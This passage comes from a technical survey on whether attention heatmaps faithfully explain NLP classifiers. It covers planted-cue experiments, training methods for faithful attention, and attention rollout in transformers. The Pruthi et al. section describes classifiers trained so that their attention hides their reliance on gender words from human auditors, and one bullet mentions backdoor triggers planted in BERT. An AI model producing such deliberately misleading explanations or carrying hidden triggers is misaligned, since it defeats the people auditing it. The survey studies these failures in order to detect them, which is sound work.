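Details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Integrated gradients, applied to BERT with the single-token cue on IMDb, had a precision of 0.99 when the blank input consisted of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision on the same cue from 0.99 to about 0.4. All these figures come from a single training run per classifier, so small differences mean little.

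### Whether attention finds the cue

Zhou and colleagues did test attention. They trained a BiLSTM with attention pooling, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, on 10,000 of the altered beer reviews. Its accuracy was over 97%, so it was clearly using the articles. Yet the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, which is little better than assigning attention at random.

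In two harder versions, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they were all "a" or all "the", regardless of the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on each version, again with accuracies above 97%. The table shows mean percentages, with the standard deviation between runs where they give it. The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.

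| Position of the cue | Cue articles: share of words | Cue articles: share of attention | Other articles: share of words | Other articles: share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9 | 10.3 ± 2.4 | – | – |
| First half | 4.1 | 15.9 ± 25.7 | 3.8 | 5.9 ± 4.0 |
| Second half | 3.8 | 12.0 ± 8.4 | 4.1 | 12.6 |

With the cue in the first half, the first classifier trained put all its attention on the right articles. That run alone would have suggested that attention works, but the other ten must have put an average of only 7% or 8% of their attention on those articles. With the cue in the second half, the useless articles got about as much attention as the useful ones.

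A likely reason is that the BiLSTM had spread information about the articles to other positions, so attention could pick it up almost anywhere. Zhou and colleagues did not test a network that doesn't mix information between positions, but Serrano and Smith's results suggest that attention would do better there.

The task itself could be explained. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. With one exception, these networks selected the articles almost perfectly when all the articles matched the label.

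### Weights that carry the label

Attention can also fall on a word that contains no evidence, because the weight itself can convey the label. In the invented example, whether the model attended to a full stop or a comma revealed the label. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) built an experiment in which this happens, in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*

In one test, researchers trained classifiers on IMDb reviews but allowed attention to fall on only nine tokens: the first five of the review and four extra ones, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The extra tokens were added to every review, so they don't indicate whether a review is positive. The part of the network that computes the attention weights reads the entire review, but the later layers receive only the weighted tokens. In one version, these layers first add up the weighted tokens. The other version processes them with a recurrent convolutional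 network, which takes their order into account.

The table shows the percentage of attention on the extra tokens, averaged over ten runs. The figures are for the training reviews, because Bai and colleagues wanted to see how the classifiers fit their data.

| Later layers | Reviews | "A" | "B", "C" and "D" together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0 | 0.3 |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1 | 93.4 |
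| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 16.1 | 0.9 |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 1.3 | 83.9 |

The classifier attends to "A" when the review is positive and to the other three tokens when it is negative, so the later layers can infer the label from which tokens receive attention. If attention measured how informative a token is, all the numbers above would be close to zero. Bai and colleagues suggest that the roles were the same in different runs because of the fixed word vectors they used, in which "A" happens to lie slightly closer to "good" than to "bad" and the other three lie closer to "bad".

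Multiplying each weight by the token's support doesn't fix such a heatmap. Suppose "A" has a support of 1 and "B" a support of −1 in every review. Then z = α_A − α_B, ignoring the other tokens' contributions, and "A" contributes most of the output in a positive review. But the evidence came from the words that determined α_A, and those words may have little weight themselves.

The design strongly encourages this behaviour. The first five tokens of a review rarely reveal its verdict, so the weights are the best way to pass on what the network has learned from the rest. In an ordinary BiLSTM classifier, the hidden states can carry that information.

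In another experiment, closer to practice, Bai and colleagues used L2X, a method that trains one network to select a few words of a text and a second network to reproduce a given classifier's output from them. The selected words serve as the explanation of that classifier. When the researchers gave the classifier only the ten words selected from each IMDb review, its prediction stayed the same for 89.2% of the reviews. When they also gave the selecting network the classifier's prediction, which should have made the selection easier, the figure dropped to 48.8%.

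They argue that the selecting network, once it had the verdict, could signal it through its choice of words, including frequent ones like "and". The second network, trained alongside it, could learn this code, but the original classifier had not been trained on it. To prevent such signaling, they first trained the second network on randomly selected words, so that the selection couldn't reveal the label, and then kept it fixed. The figure rose to 97.1%, which supports their explanation.

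### What a heatmap without shading can prove

An auditor might use a heatmap to argue that a classifier ignored certain words. For example, if a program that sorts people by occupation puts no attention on "she" or "Mr.", the auditor might conclude that gender played no part. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether this inference is sound in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose tasks in which certain words were needed for high accuracy, and penalized attention to those words during training.

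Pruthi and colleagues used four tasks. In the first, classifiers read short biographies and separated surgeons from other physicians. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful cue. In the second, the label was the person's gender, which the researchers had assigned from the pronouns alone. The third used film-review sentences, each followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the penalty applied to the whole review sentence. In the fourth, classifiers predicted from a recommendation letter whether a student was admitted, and the penalised words were the student's rank and percentile.

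The table gives percentages for the stronger of two penalties. BERT's attention is the average over its heads. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of networks trained without the words in question.

| Network and task | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention on the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | < 0.01 |
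| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| BiLSTM, letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | < 0.01 |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | < 0.001 |
| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | < 0.001 |
| BERT, film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | < 0.001 |
| BERT, letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | < 0.01 |

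The gap between the first column of figures and the accuracy with the penalty is evidence that the classifiers still used the words. This evidence is very strong for gender, where no classifier without pronouns came near 100%. For occupation, the gap is only two or three points, which proves that the classifiers relied on gender in some decisions but doesn't show how many.

The BiLSTM's results on two tasks are less clear. On film reviews, the penalty lowered its accuracy by 16 points, though it still did better than chance. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to satisfy both demands. On the letters, its accuracy fell to the level of a network without ranks and percentiles, so there is no sign that it still relied on them.

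Pruthi and colleagues also examined how information from the pronouns reached the output. After training the BiLSTM on the gender task, they set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero, and the model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The encoder had moved the information to neighbouring positions.

A simpler network that doesn't mix words fell to about 50% in the same test, so it had depended on the tiny remaining weights. During training, the vectors of its penalised words had grown much longer. A weight of 0.008 with a support of 500 contributes as much to the output as a weight of 0.8 with a support of 5.

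Three graduate students then judged heatmaps from three BiLSTM occupation classifiers, each about 96% accurate. They saw 50 examples from each classifier and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the examples from the normal classifier, and for none of those from the penalised classifier or from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly). The normal classifier scored 3.00, the penalised one 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary often put all its attention on one uninformative token, which made people suspicious. The penalised classifier still highlighted sensible words like "medicine".

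Three raters are very few, even though they agreed almost perfectly. There is also no known correct answer for individual biographies, so the 66% could be too high or too low. But the study didn't need many raters to make its main point, which is that when a heatmap leaves out the gender words, its reader can't tell whether the classifier uses gender.

### From planted cues to ordinary training

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) point out in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that earlier work used an extreme case, artificial tokens that always determine the label. They used actors' names in IMDb reviews instead. They paired one actor with positive reviews and another with negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, to classify the reviews.

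When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, about 75 texts, average accuracy was 77% on reviews with their original names. It fell by 33 points when a review contained the name of the actor associated with the opposite label. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every review with a conflicting name wrong. Accuracy on these reviews fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time. The invented film title *Moonport* is therefore a realistic kind of shortcut, and a small number of reviews may be enough to create it.

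One of the classifier's attention heads gave these names more attention than random names. Eshuijs and colleagues knew to look at this head because they had first intervened in the network to find which heads affected the output.

Other recent studies extend the method, mostly with scores other than attention:

- *Partial reliance.* *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images of each class and checks whether an explanation changes as the classifier comes to depend on it. Its own method followed the change closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.
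- *Missing evidence.* Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared pairs of film-review sentences that differed in a known way. They scored features inside GPT-2 with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. It located inserted sentiment fairly well (0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but for deleted sentiment it was close to guessing (0.520).
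- *Hidden triggers.* *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) plants a rare word in the training data of a BERT classifier. A score that combines attention with gradients makes the word stand out clearly, which doesn't show that attention alone would.
- *Cues that nobody planted.* *UNMASK* (2026) looks for training texts in which a suspected cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's label more often there than in texts without the cue, it may be relying on it. Other words could cause the same pattern, so this is only a first screening before tests with altered texts.

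The same logic applies to explanations in words. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares language models' statements about what influenced an answer with the measured influence.

Results from deliberately altered classifiers may not apply to ordinary ones, because few developers train a network to hide something. Tutek and Šnajder summarise Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence as saying that misleading attention weights exist, but ordinary training seldom arrives at them. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the penalised networks as typical, but it is less convincing against Zhou and colleagues, whose classifiers' attention weights missed the cue without any penalty. However, their labels were random and the cue was the only evidence, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary classifiers.

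Even if misleading weights are rare, someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell whether its weights are misleading. Pruthi and colleagues make the related point that any insight from attention weights would depend on knowing what the network was trained to do. Researchers disagree about how much a low rate of failure matters. Tutek and Šnajder cite Rudin's view that even a small fraction of misleading explanations makes a model's other explanations untrustworthy, and Lipton's more lenient view that we can still trust a model if people would make mistakes on the same cases.

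A developer can do the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend, which is to train a similar classifier on data with a known cue and check that the chosen explanation method finds it. An auditor usually can't retrain the classifier, but doesn't need a heatmap if the suspected cue is known. The auditor can replace "Ms." with "Mr." and "she" with "he" in a biography, then run the classifier again to test directly whether those words affect its prediction.

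## Training methods meant to make attention faithful

A developer who trains the classifier can also try to prevent misleading attention weights by changing the network or the loss. The proposed methods address different faults, and researchers have judged them by different tests, some of which reward opposite behaviour.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder blame the gap between words and hidden states on training with sentence labels alone, which does nothing to counter an LSTM's tendency to forget individual words. They therefore trained BiLSTM classifiers on an additional word-level task.

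One version, called tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state h_i and the vector x_i of the word at the same position. For a text of T tokens, the penalty is

L_tying = (δ/T) Σ_i ‖h_i − x_i‖²

where δ sets its strength. In "Aspirin may reduce swelling", the ordinary loss doesn't stop the encoder from exchanging the hidden states of "may" and "swelling", but this penalty discourages it. Suppose the hidden states in that example equal the word vectors. After the exchange, "may" has the state (0, 1) instead of (2, 0), and "swelling" the reverse. Each squared distance is 5, so the penalty rises from 0 to 10δ/4 = 2.5δ.

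The other version adds masked-word prediction, which was also used to pretrain BERT. The researchers hide some words at random, and the network has to recover each one from the hidden state at its position. They also tried simply appending each word's vector to its hidden state.

The table gives F1 in percent for the usual form of attention, averaged over five runs. The number in brackets is the change in F1 from shuffling the weights after training.

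| Task | Ordinary training | Word vector appended | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

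Tying made every classifier depend more on its attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Masked-word prediction also increased this dependence here, lowering F1 by up to 2.7 points, but its effect was less reliable. With dot-product attention, a simpler way of computing the scores, shuffling the attention weights hurt the masked-word version slightly less than the ordinary network on SST and IMDb.

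The largest drops probably overstate the effect. After shuffling, the masked-word classifier for 20 Newsgroups had an F1 of about 25, whereas guessing between two classes of similar size would give about 50. Presumably, the network defaults to predicting the negative class when shuffling dilutes the evidence, which sharply lowers F1 for the positive class.

Appending the word vector to each hidden state preserves the word, but that isn't enough to make attention faithful. Tutek and Šnajder also tested adding the word vector to the hidden state, which behaved much the same under shuffling. On AG News, adding it raised the mutual information between common words' vectors and their hidden states from 1.94 to 5.47, compared with 4.08 for tying. Yet a single hidden state still gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.82, down from 0.89, while tying lowered it to 0.62. With the word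 vector added, the hidden states contained their own words but still carried information about the label from the rest of the text, so it mattered little which of them got the attention.

### Whether fragility is a virtue

Tutek and Šnajder consider a classifier more interpretable if changing its attention weights ruins its decisions, because fewer alternative explanations then remain. This is a reasonable reply to the experiments in which shuffling the weights made no difference, since weights that hardly affect the output can't explain much of it.

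But a classifier can be fragile, meaning that its verdict changes when its attention weights change, and still produce misleading heatmaps. A BiLSTM that gathers all its evidence at the full stop would be very fragile, yet a reader would learn nothing about the words from its heatmap. Conversely, a classifier that finds ten clear complaints in a review may keep its verdict under many different sets of weights, all of which fall on real evidence.

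Tying makes the full-stop solution less likely because it pulls the state at the full stop towards the full stop's own vector. But tying is only a penalty, so training can still move the evidence there if doing so lowers the classification loss enough. A very strong penalty would prevent this, but only by stopping the encoder from using context.

None of Tutek and Šnajder's tests removed words from the text, so their claim that the methods make attention more faithful is still partly untested. They also rely on a human reader's judgement to define the decision-relevant words, so their criterion for faithfulness partly depends on plausibility. They call the improved method "by no means foolproof". In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, the effect of adding layers differed between methods. With tying, the drop from shuffling shrank from 43.3 points with one BiLSTM layer to 21.3 with three, but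 with masked-word prediction it grew from 26.5 to 84.5, so there is no clear rule for deeper networks.

### Hidden states that are too alike

Attention also loses its influence if the hidden states resemble each other. Let h̄ be the plain average of the states in a text and d_i the difference between state i and that average. With a linear output layer,

z = w · h̄ + Σ_i α_i (w · d_i)

The first term doesn't contain the weights. If the differences are small, it determines nearly the whole output, and almost any weights will do.

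In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of LSTM classifiers often point in very similar directions. They changed the network and its training to make these states more diverse. They reported that the attention weights then ranked the hidden states more accurately by their effect on the prediction, and agreed better with gradient-based scores. Human raters also found the explanations plausible.

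Making the hidden states diverse makes the output depend on the attention weights, but it doesn't tie each state to its own word. For example, an encoder could store each word in the state at the next position. The states would be as diverse as the words, and shuffling the weights would make the predictions much worse, but every highlight would be one word too far to the right.

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the heatmap highlights only a few words. A zero weight guarantees that the pooled vector contains nothing from the hidden state at that position, but the word there may still have influenced the prediction through other hidden states. Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM, for example, still recognised gender with no attention on the pronouns. Meister and colleagues, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), found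 only a weak relationship between words and the hidden states at the same positions, with or without sparse attention. They concluded that sparsity may even make attention less suitable for understanding a model. A heatmap with fewer highlighted words is easier to read, but readers may also trust it too much.

### Training with disturbed attention

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) treated the sensitivity of attention as the fault to correct. Their method is adversarial training, which deliberately makes the training examples harder. At each step, it calculates the small change in the attention scores that would most increase the loss, applies it, and trains the classifier to be right both with and without the change. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the scores of a text, the change is

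r = ε g / ‖g‖

where ε sets its size. In the aspirin example, with ε = 1, the change lowers the score of "may" and raises the other three. The weight of "may" falls from 0.81 to 0.57, and the probability of uncertainty from 0.91 to 0.80.

A second version computes the change from the differences between the words' scores, which is meant to make those differences clearer. For comparison, Kitada and Iyatomi also trained classifiers with random changes. The table gives F1 in percent, followed by Pearson's correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based word score.

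| Training | SST | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 / 0.65 | 88.8 / 0.79 | 95.1 / 0.89 | 95.3 / 0.82 |
| Random changes | 81.9 / 0.53 | 89.8 / 0.63 | 96.1 / 0.88 | 96.1 / 0.79 |
| Adversarial | 81.7 / 0.85 | 90.0 / 0.82 | 96.7 / 0.87 | 96.1 / 0.84 |
| Adversarial, from differences | 82.2 / 0.88 | 90.2 / 0.86 | 96.6 / 0.90 | 96.2 / 0.89 |

The method requires extra computation but doesn't reduce accuracy. Most of the gain in F1 also appears with random changes, so it comes largely from training with noise. The higher correlations appear only with adversarial training.

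Kitada and Iyatomi report a correlation of 0.89 between attention and gradients for an ordinary classifier on 20 Newsgroups (first row), where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.1. Kitada and Iyatomi switched to Pearson's correlation because of the noise among low-ranked words. Pearson's correlation depends mostly on the few words with large scores, so attention and gradients may well agree about those. The networks and their training also differ somewhat, so the change of measure may not explain the whole gap.

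Apart from some heatmaps, Kitada and Iyatomi's only evidence that the attention became more interpretable is its correlation with gradients. Some agreement is expected because the attention weight contributes to the gradient score, as in other such classifiers. A classifier can also learn to withstand changes to its attention in two different ways. It can give "may" such a high score that the change hardly matters, which makes the heatmap clearer, or it can copy the evidence from "may" into all the hidden states, which makes the heatmap meaningless. The loss doesn't distinguish between these solutions. Tutek and Šnajder would welcome a classifier that fails when its attention changes, whereas Kitada and Iyatomi train theirs not to fail. In either case, it is still necessary to check which words the decision depends on.

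### Selecting words before classifying

A stricter approach gives the classifier only a small part of the text. One network, the selector, processes the full text and selects some words. A second network, the predictor, assigns the label using only those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced a well-known version that trains both networks together, with penalties for selecting many words or scattered ones. Because a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, the method has to sample selections and estimate how to improve them, which makes training harder.

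In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues separated extraction from classification. They trained an ordinary classifier, used its word scores, such as attention weights, to extract part of each text, and then trained a second classifier on the extracts alone. The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because they only have to select words that the second can use to predict the label.

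Both designs guarantee that the predictor used only the selected words, so changing the rest of the text can't change the label if the selection stays the same. An attention weight close to zero in a BiLSTM doesn't guarantee this. The predictor may not use every selected word, however, and the selector's choice can depend on words it leaves out. For example, given "*Moonport* has superb acting and an awful script", a selector that has learned to associate the title with negative reviews could pass on only "awful", and the predictor would label the sentence negative. With a different title, the selector might pass on only "superb" instead, so the title can affect the label without being highlighted.

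In the extreme case, the selected words encode the label without being evidence for it, as Bai and colleagues suspected in their experiment with L2X. When the networks are trained separately, as in Jain and colleagues' work, training no longer favors a shared code. A code can still arise, because the first classifier's word scores can depend on its prediction, and the new classifier can learn any pattern in the extracts that reveals that prediction.

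The approach can also work well. In Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, such networks usually picked the grammatical articles that determined the label. The approach suits texts whose evidence fits into a few phrases. If the label depends on the tone of the whole document, the predictor will lack the information it needs and be less accurate.

### Guiding attention with human marks

If some texts have word-level labels, a developer can train the attention weights on them directly. Rei and Søgaard did this in *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2019), a sequel to their work on zero-shot labelling. They trained one network on both sentence and word labels, and each task improved the other. This helps the writing tutor, which needs to highlight the right words, but accurate highlighting does not by itself show that attention is faithful.

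In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) claim that training attention to match human rationales makes it faithful in hate speech detection. They fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. Annotators had also marked the words that justified an offensive or hateful label. For one of BERT's attention heads, the researchers penalized the squared difference between its weights and these marks.

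The table compares their method, called SRA, with published results for other BERT classifiers. IoU F1 counts an explanation as a match if it overlaps the human marks by more than half. AUPRC measures how well the scores rank the marked words, without a threshold.

| Network and explanation | Label F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
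| Ordinary BERT, attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Earlier attention training, attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Earlier attention training, LIME | 0.687 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| SRA, attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

SRA's highlighted words match the human marks far more often than ordinary BERT's do. SRA ranks words no better than BERT, so part of the improvement comes from separating the marked words more clearly from the rest. The results of the two faithfulness tests conflict. SRA's highlighted words alone support the prediction better than BERT's do, but removing them weakens the prediction slightly less.

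Even this comparison is rough, because Eilertsen and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the BERT they trained themselves without the penalty. They do report one measure of its fairness, how well it separates toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups. The published BERT scores 0.762 on this measure, their own BERT without the penalty 0.717, and SRA 0.714. Most of the drop therefore occurs without the penalty, and the small fall in comprehensiveness could also have a cause other than the penalty.

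Other results from these experiments suggest that the penalty mostly changed which words the attention weights highlighted. As its strength increased from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while label F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694. Training any of the 12 heads in the same layer also gave nearly the same result. If a developer can direct any of these heads to the marked words and the classifier performs as before, the match shows that the head has learned the marks, but not that the classifier now uses them to decide.

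Readers also don't always agree on which words to mark. In the HateXplain post "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back", while SRA attended most to "hate" and "all". Eilertsen and colleagues present this as an improvement, but many readers would consider the opening words the offensive part.

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining several annotators' marks. One method they tested trains BERT to predict hidden marks before training it to classify posts. Replacing majority votes with graded labels and marks, and changing the loss to suit them, raised this method's IoU F1 on HateXplain from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered its comprehensiveness from 0.479 to 0.370. On Portuguese comments, however, SRA with majority votes scored highest on both measures. Each method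 ran with a single random seed. Agreement with people (IoU F1) and faithfulness (comprehensiveness) can evidently improve together, but improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

### Random marks as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which words humans mark. They trained the attention of the transformers BERT and DeBERTa either on human marks or, as a control, on the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. The tasks were sentiment, hate speech and stance towards a topic. Attention training improved label F1 most when there were only 100 or 200 training texts, and random words often helped as much as human marks.

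Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra loss acts as noise and keeps the network from memorising its training data. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. The ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but networks trained with either kind of marks did not. Higher accuracy after attention training is therefore no evidence that a classifier has adopted human reasons.

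They also computed SHAP scores for the trained classifiers. Classifiers whose attention agreed better with the human marks did not have SHAP scores that agreed better with those marks. They cite similar findings from 2025 by Ferreira and colleagues, who used other explanation methods.

A test with a planted cue gave clearer results. In part of a training set of 500 film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues changed sentence-ending punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and to question marks in negative ones. They then tested the classifiers on unmodified reviews and on reviews whose punctuation contradicted the sentiment. The table shows F1 for these two tests, in that order, averaged over three runs. The results for each network are for the attention loss they chose for closer study.

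| Network and share of training reviews with the cue | No attention training | Random words | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.90 / 0.27 |
| BERT, 75% | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | 0.88 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.37 |

Here the human marks did change what the classifiers relied on, and random words mostly didn't. The size of the effect depended on the loss. With squared error, DeBERTa did no better with human marks than with random words. A stronger penalty generally made human marks more effective. The SHAP scores did not reflect the change, so their stability on the ordinary datasets is weak evidence that nothing changed there.

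The BERT classifier in the second row is the most worrying. It learned enough about sentiment from the human marks to classify most unmodified reviews correctly, but when the punctuation contradicted the words, it classified by the punctuation almost every time. If its attention follows the human marks, as the training intends, the heatmap for such a review will highlight "awful" but not the exclamation marks that determined the classification.

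## Attention in transformers and in classifiers built on large language models

The 2019 dispute was about networks with one attention layer, whose weighted average goes straight to the output layer. BERT in its standard size has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 100 tokens, it computes 144 × 100 × 100 attention weights, or about 1.4 million, but a heatmap of the text shows only one number per token. Anyone making a heatmap therefore has to choose among the weights or combine them.

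### What a single layer leaves out

In a transformer, attention adds to a vector that is already there. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes, apart from some rescaling steps,

x′ = x + (weighted average of transformed token vectors)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately. The terms x and x′ on the right are residual connections, which carry a vector past the attention step and the MLP. If x is long and the weighted average is short, rearranging the weights in this layer changes very little. Because the MLPs are nonlinear, the exact formula for attention pooling with a linear output, in which every token contributes its weight times its support, also doesn't hold here.

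Some tokens receive large attention weights regardless of what they mean. In generative language models, which produce text one token at a time, this is often the first token of the text, known as an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered this effect while measuring how attention declines with distance. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, appeared to give a token 100 positions back 3.7 times as much attention as one 5 positions back, because in their sampling the position 100 tokens back could be the start of the text. In BERT, the separator token also receives large weights, but its short vectors add little to a head's output.

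Many heads also matter little. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) pruned heads from a translation model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original quality with only 21% of its attention parameters. A heatmap that averages all heads may therefore mostly reflect heads the model could do without.

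### Which weights people read

For a BERT classifier, people usually read the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to the other tokens, averaged over the heads. This is a sensible starting point because the output layer receives only the classification token's final vector. But by the last layer, each token's vector also contains a lot of information from other tokens, so a large weight on "awful" may have brought in information about other words instead.

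Another option is to display the attention weights from a single head. Bujel and colleagues picked the head that best matched human word labels. Choosing a head this way requires such labels and favours plausible heatmaps.

A generative model has no classification token, so *Sentinel* (2025), a method for shortening long prompts, reads the attention weights from the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its first word. For each head in each layer, it computes the share of attention on the supplied text that goes to a given sentence. A small classifier then learns to turn these shares into a score for the sentence. Sentinel therefore doesn't have to assume that all heads are equally informative, but it scores sentences rather than words.

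### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input tokens. They averaged the heads of each layer into one matrix A, in which row i contains the weights that position i gives to every position. To allow for the residual connection around attention, they mixed in the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping its own vector:

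Â = (A + I) / 2

Attention rollout is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

The table shows the weights for an invented model with two layers and a text of two tokens, the classification token C and a word W. Each cell gives the weight on C, followed by the weight on W.

| Position | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â | Rollout R |
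|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.585, 0.415 |
| W | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.375, 0.625 |

The last layer alone gives W a weight of 0.1. Rollout gives it 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415, because C had already received information from W in the first layer and mostly kept it.

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it would still give W 0.415 even if W's transformed vector in the first layer were zero and C received nothing from it there. The factor of one half is also a convention, since the model may keep far more of x than it adds. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout only as a description of how attention passes information along, and notes that a transformer block also contains residual connections, normalisation and MLPs.

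Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted, with 96% accuracy, whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention, averaged across 2,000 texts.

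| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout is far better than the raw weights of the last layer, which people usually display. But the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well as rollout over all six layers, presumably because each vector at that point still represents its own token.

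Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients on 100 texts for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained on film-review sentences. The correlation was 0.09 for the raw weights of the last layer and 0.13 for rollout, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 in the small model. Rollout's good results on one simple grammatical task are therefore weak support for using it on a sentiment classifier.

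Rollout also can't show which answer a word supports. In a sentence that begins "the article on" and later contains "large systems", the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout gave high weights to both "article" and "systems", although a plural noun is evidence for the wrong answer.

In a generative model, rollout is also biased toward earlier tokens, because each token can attend only to itself and those before it. Suppose the second of two tokens always divides its attention equally between them. Its row in Â is then (0.25, 0.75) in every layer, while the first token's row is (1, 0). After 12 layers, the second token's own share is 0.75¹², or 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction, and they advise correcting for it first.

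### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication across layers but changed what goes into each matrix. For a chosen label, they compute the gradient ∇A, which measures how much the label's score would rise if an attention weight rose slightly. They multiply it, entry by entry, by a relevance score R for the same weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

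Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The product of these matrices over all layers replaces rollout, and the classification token's row gives the word scores.

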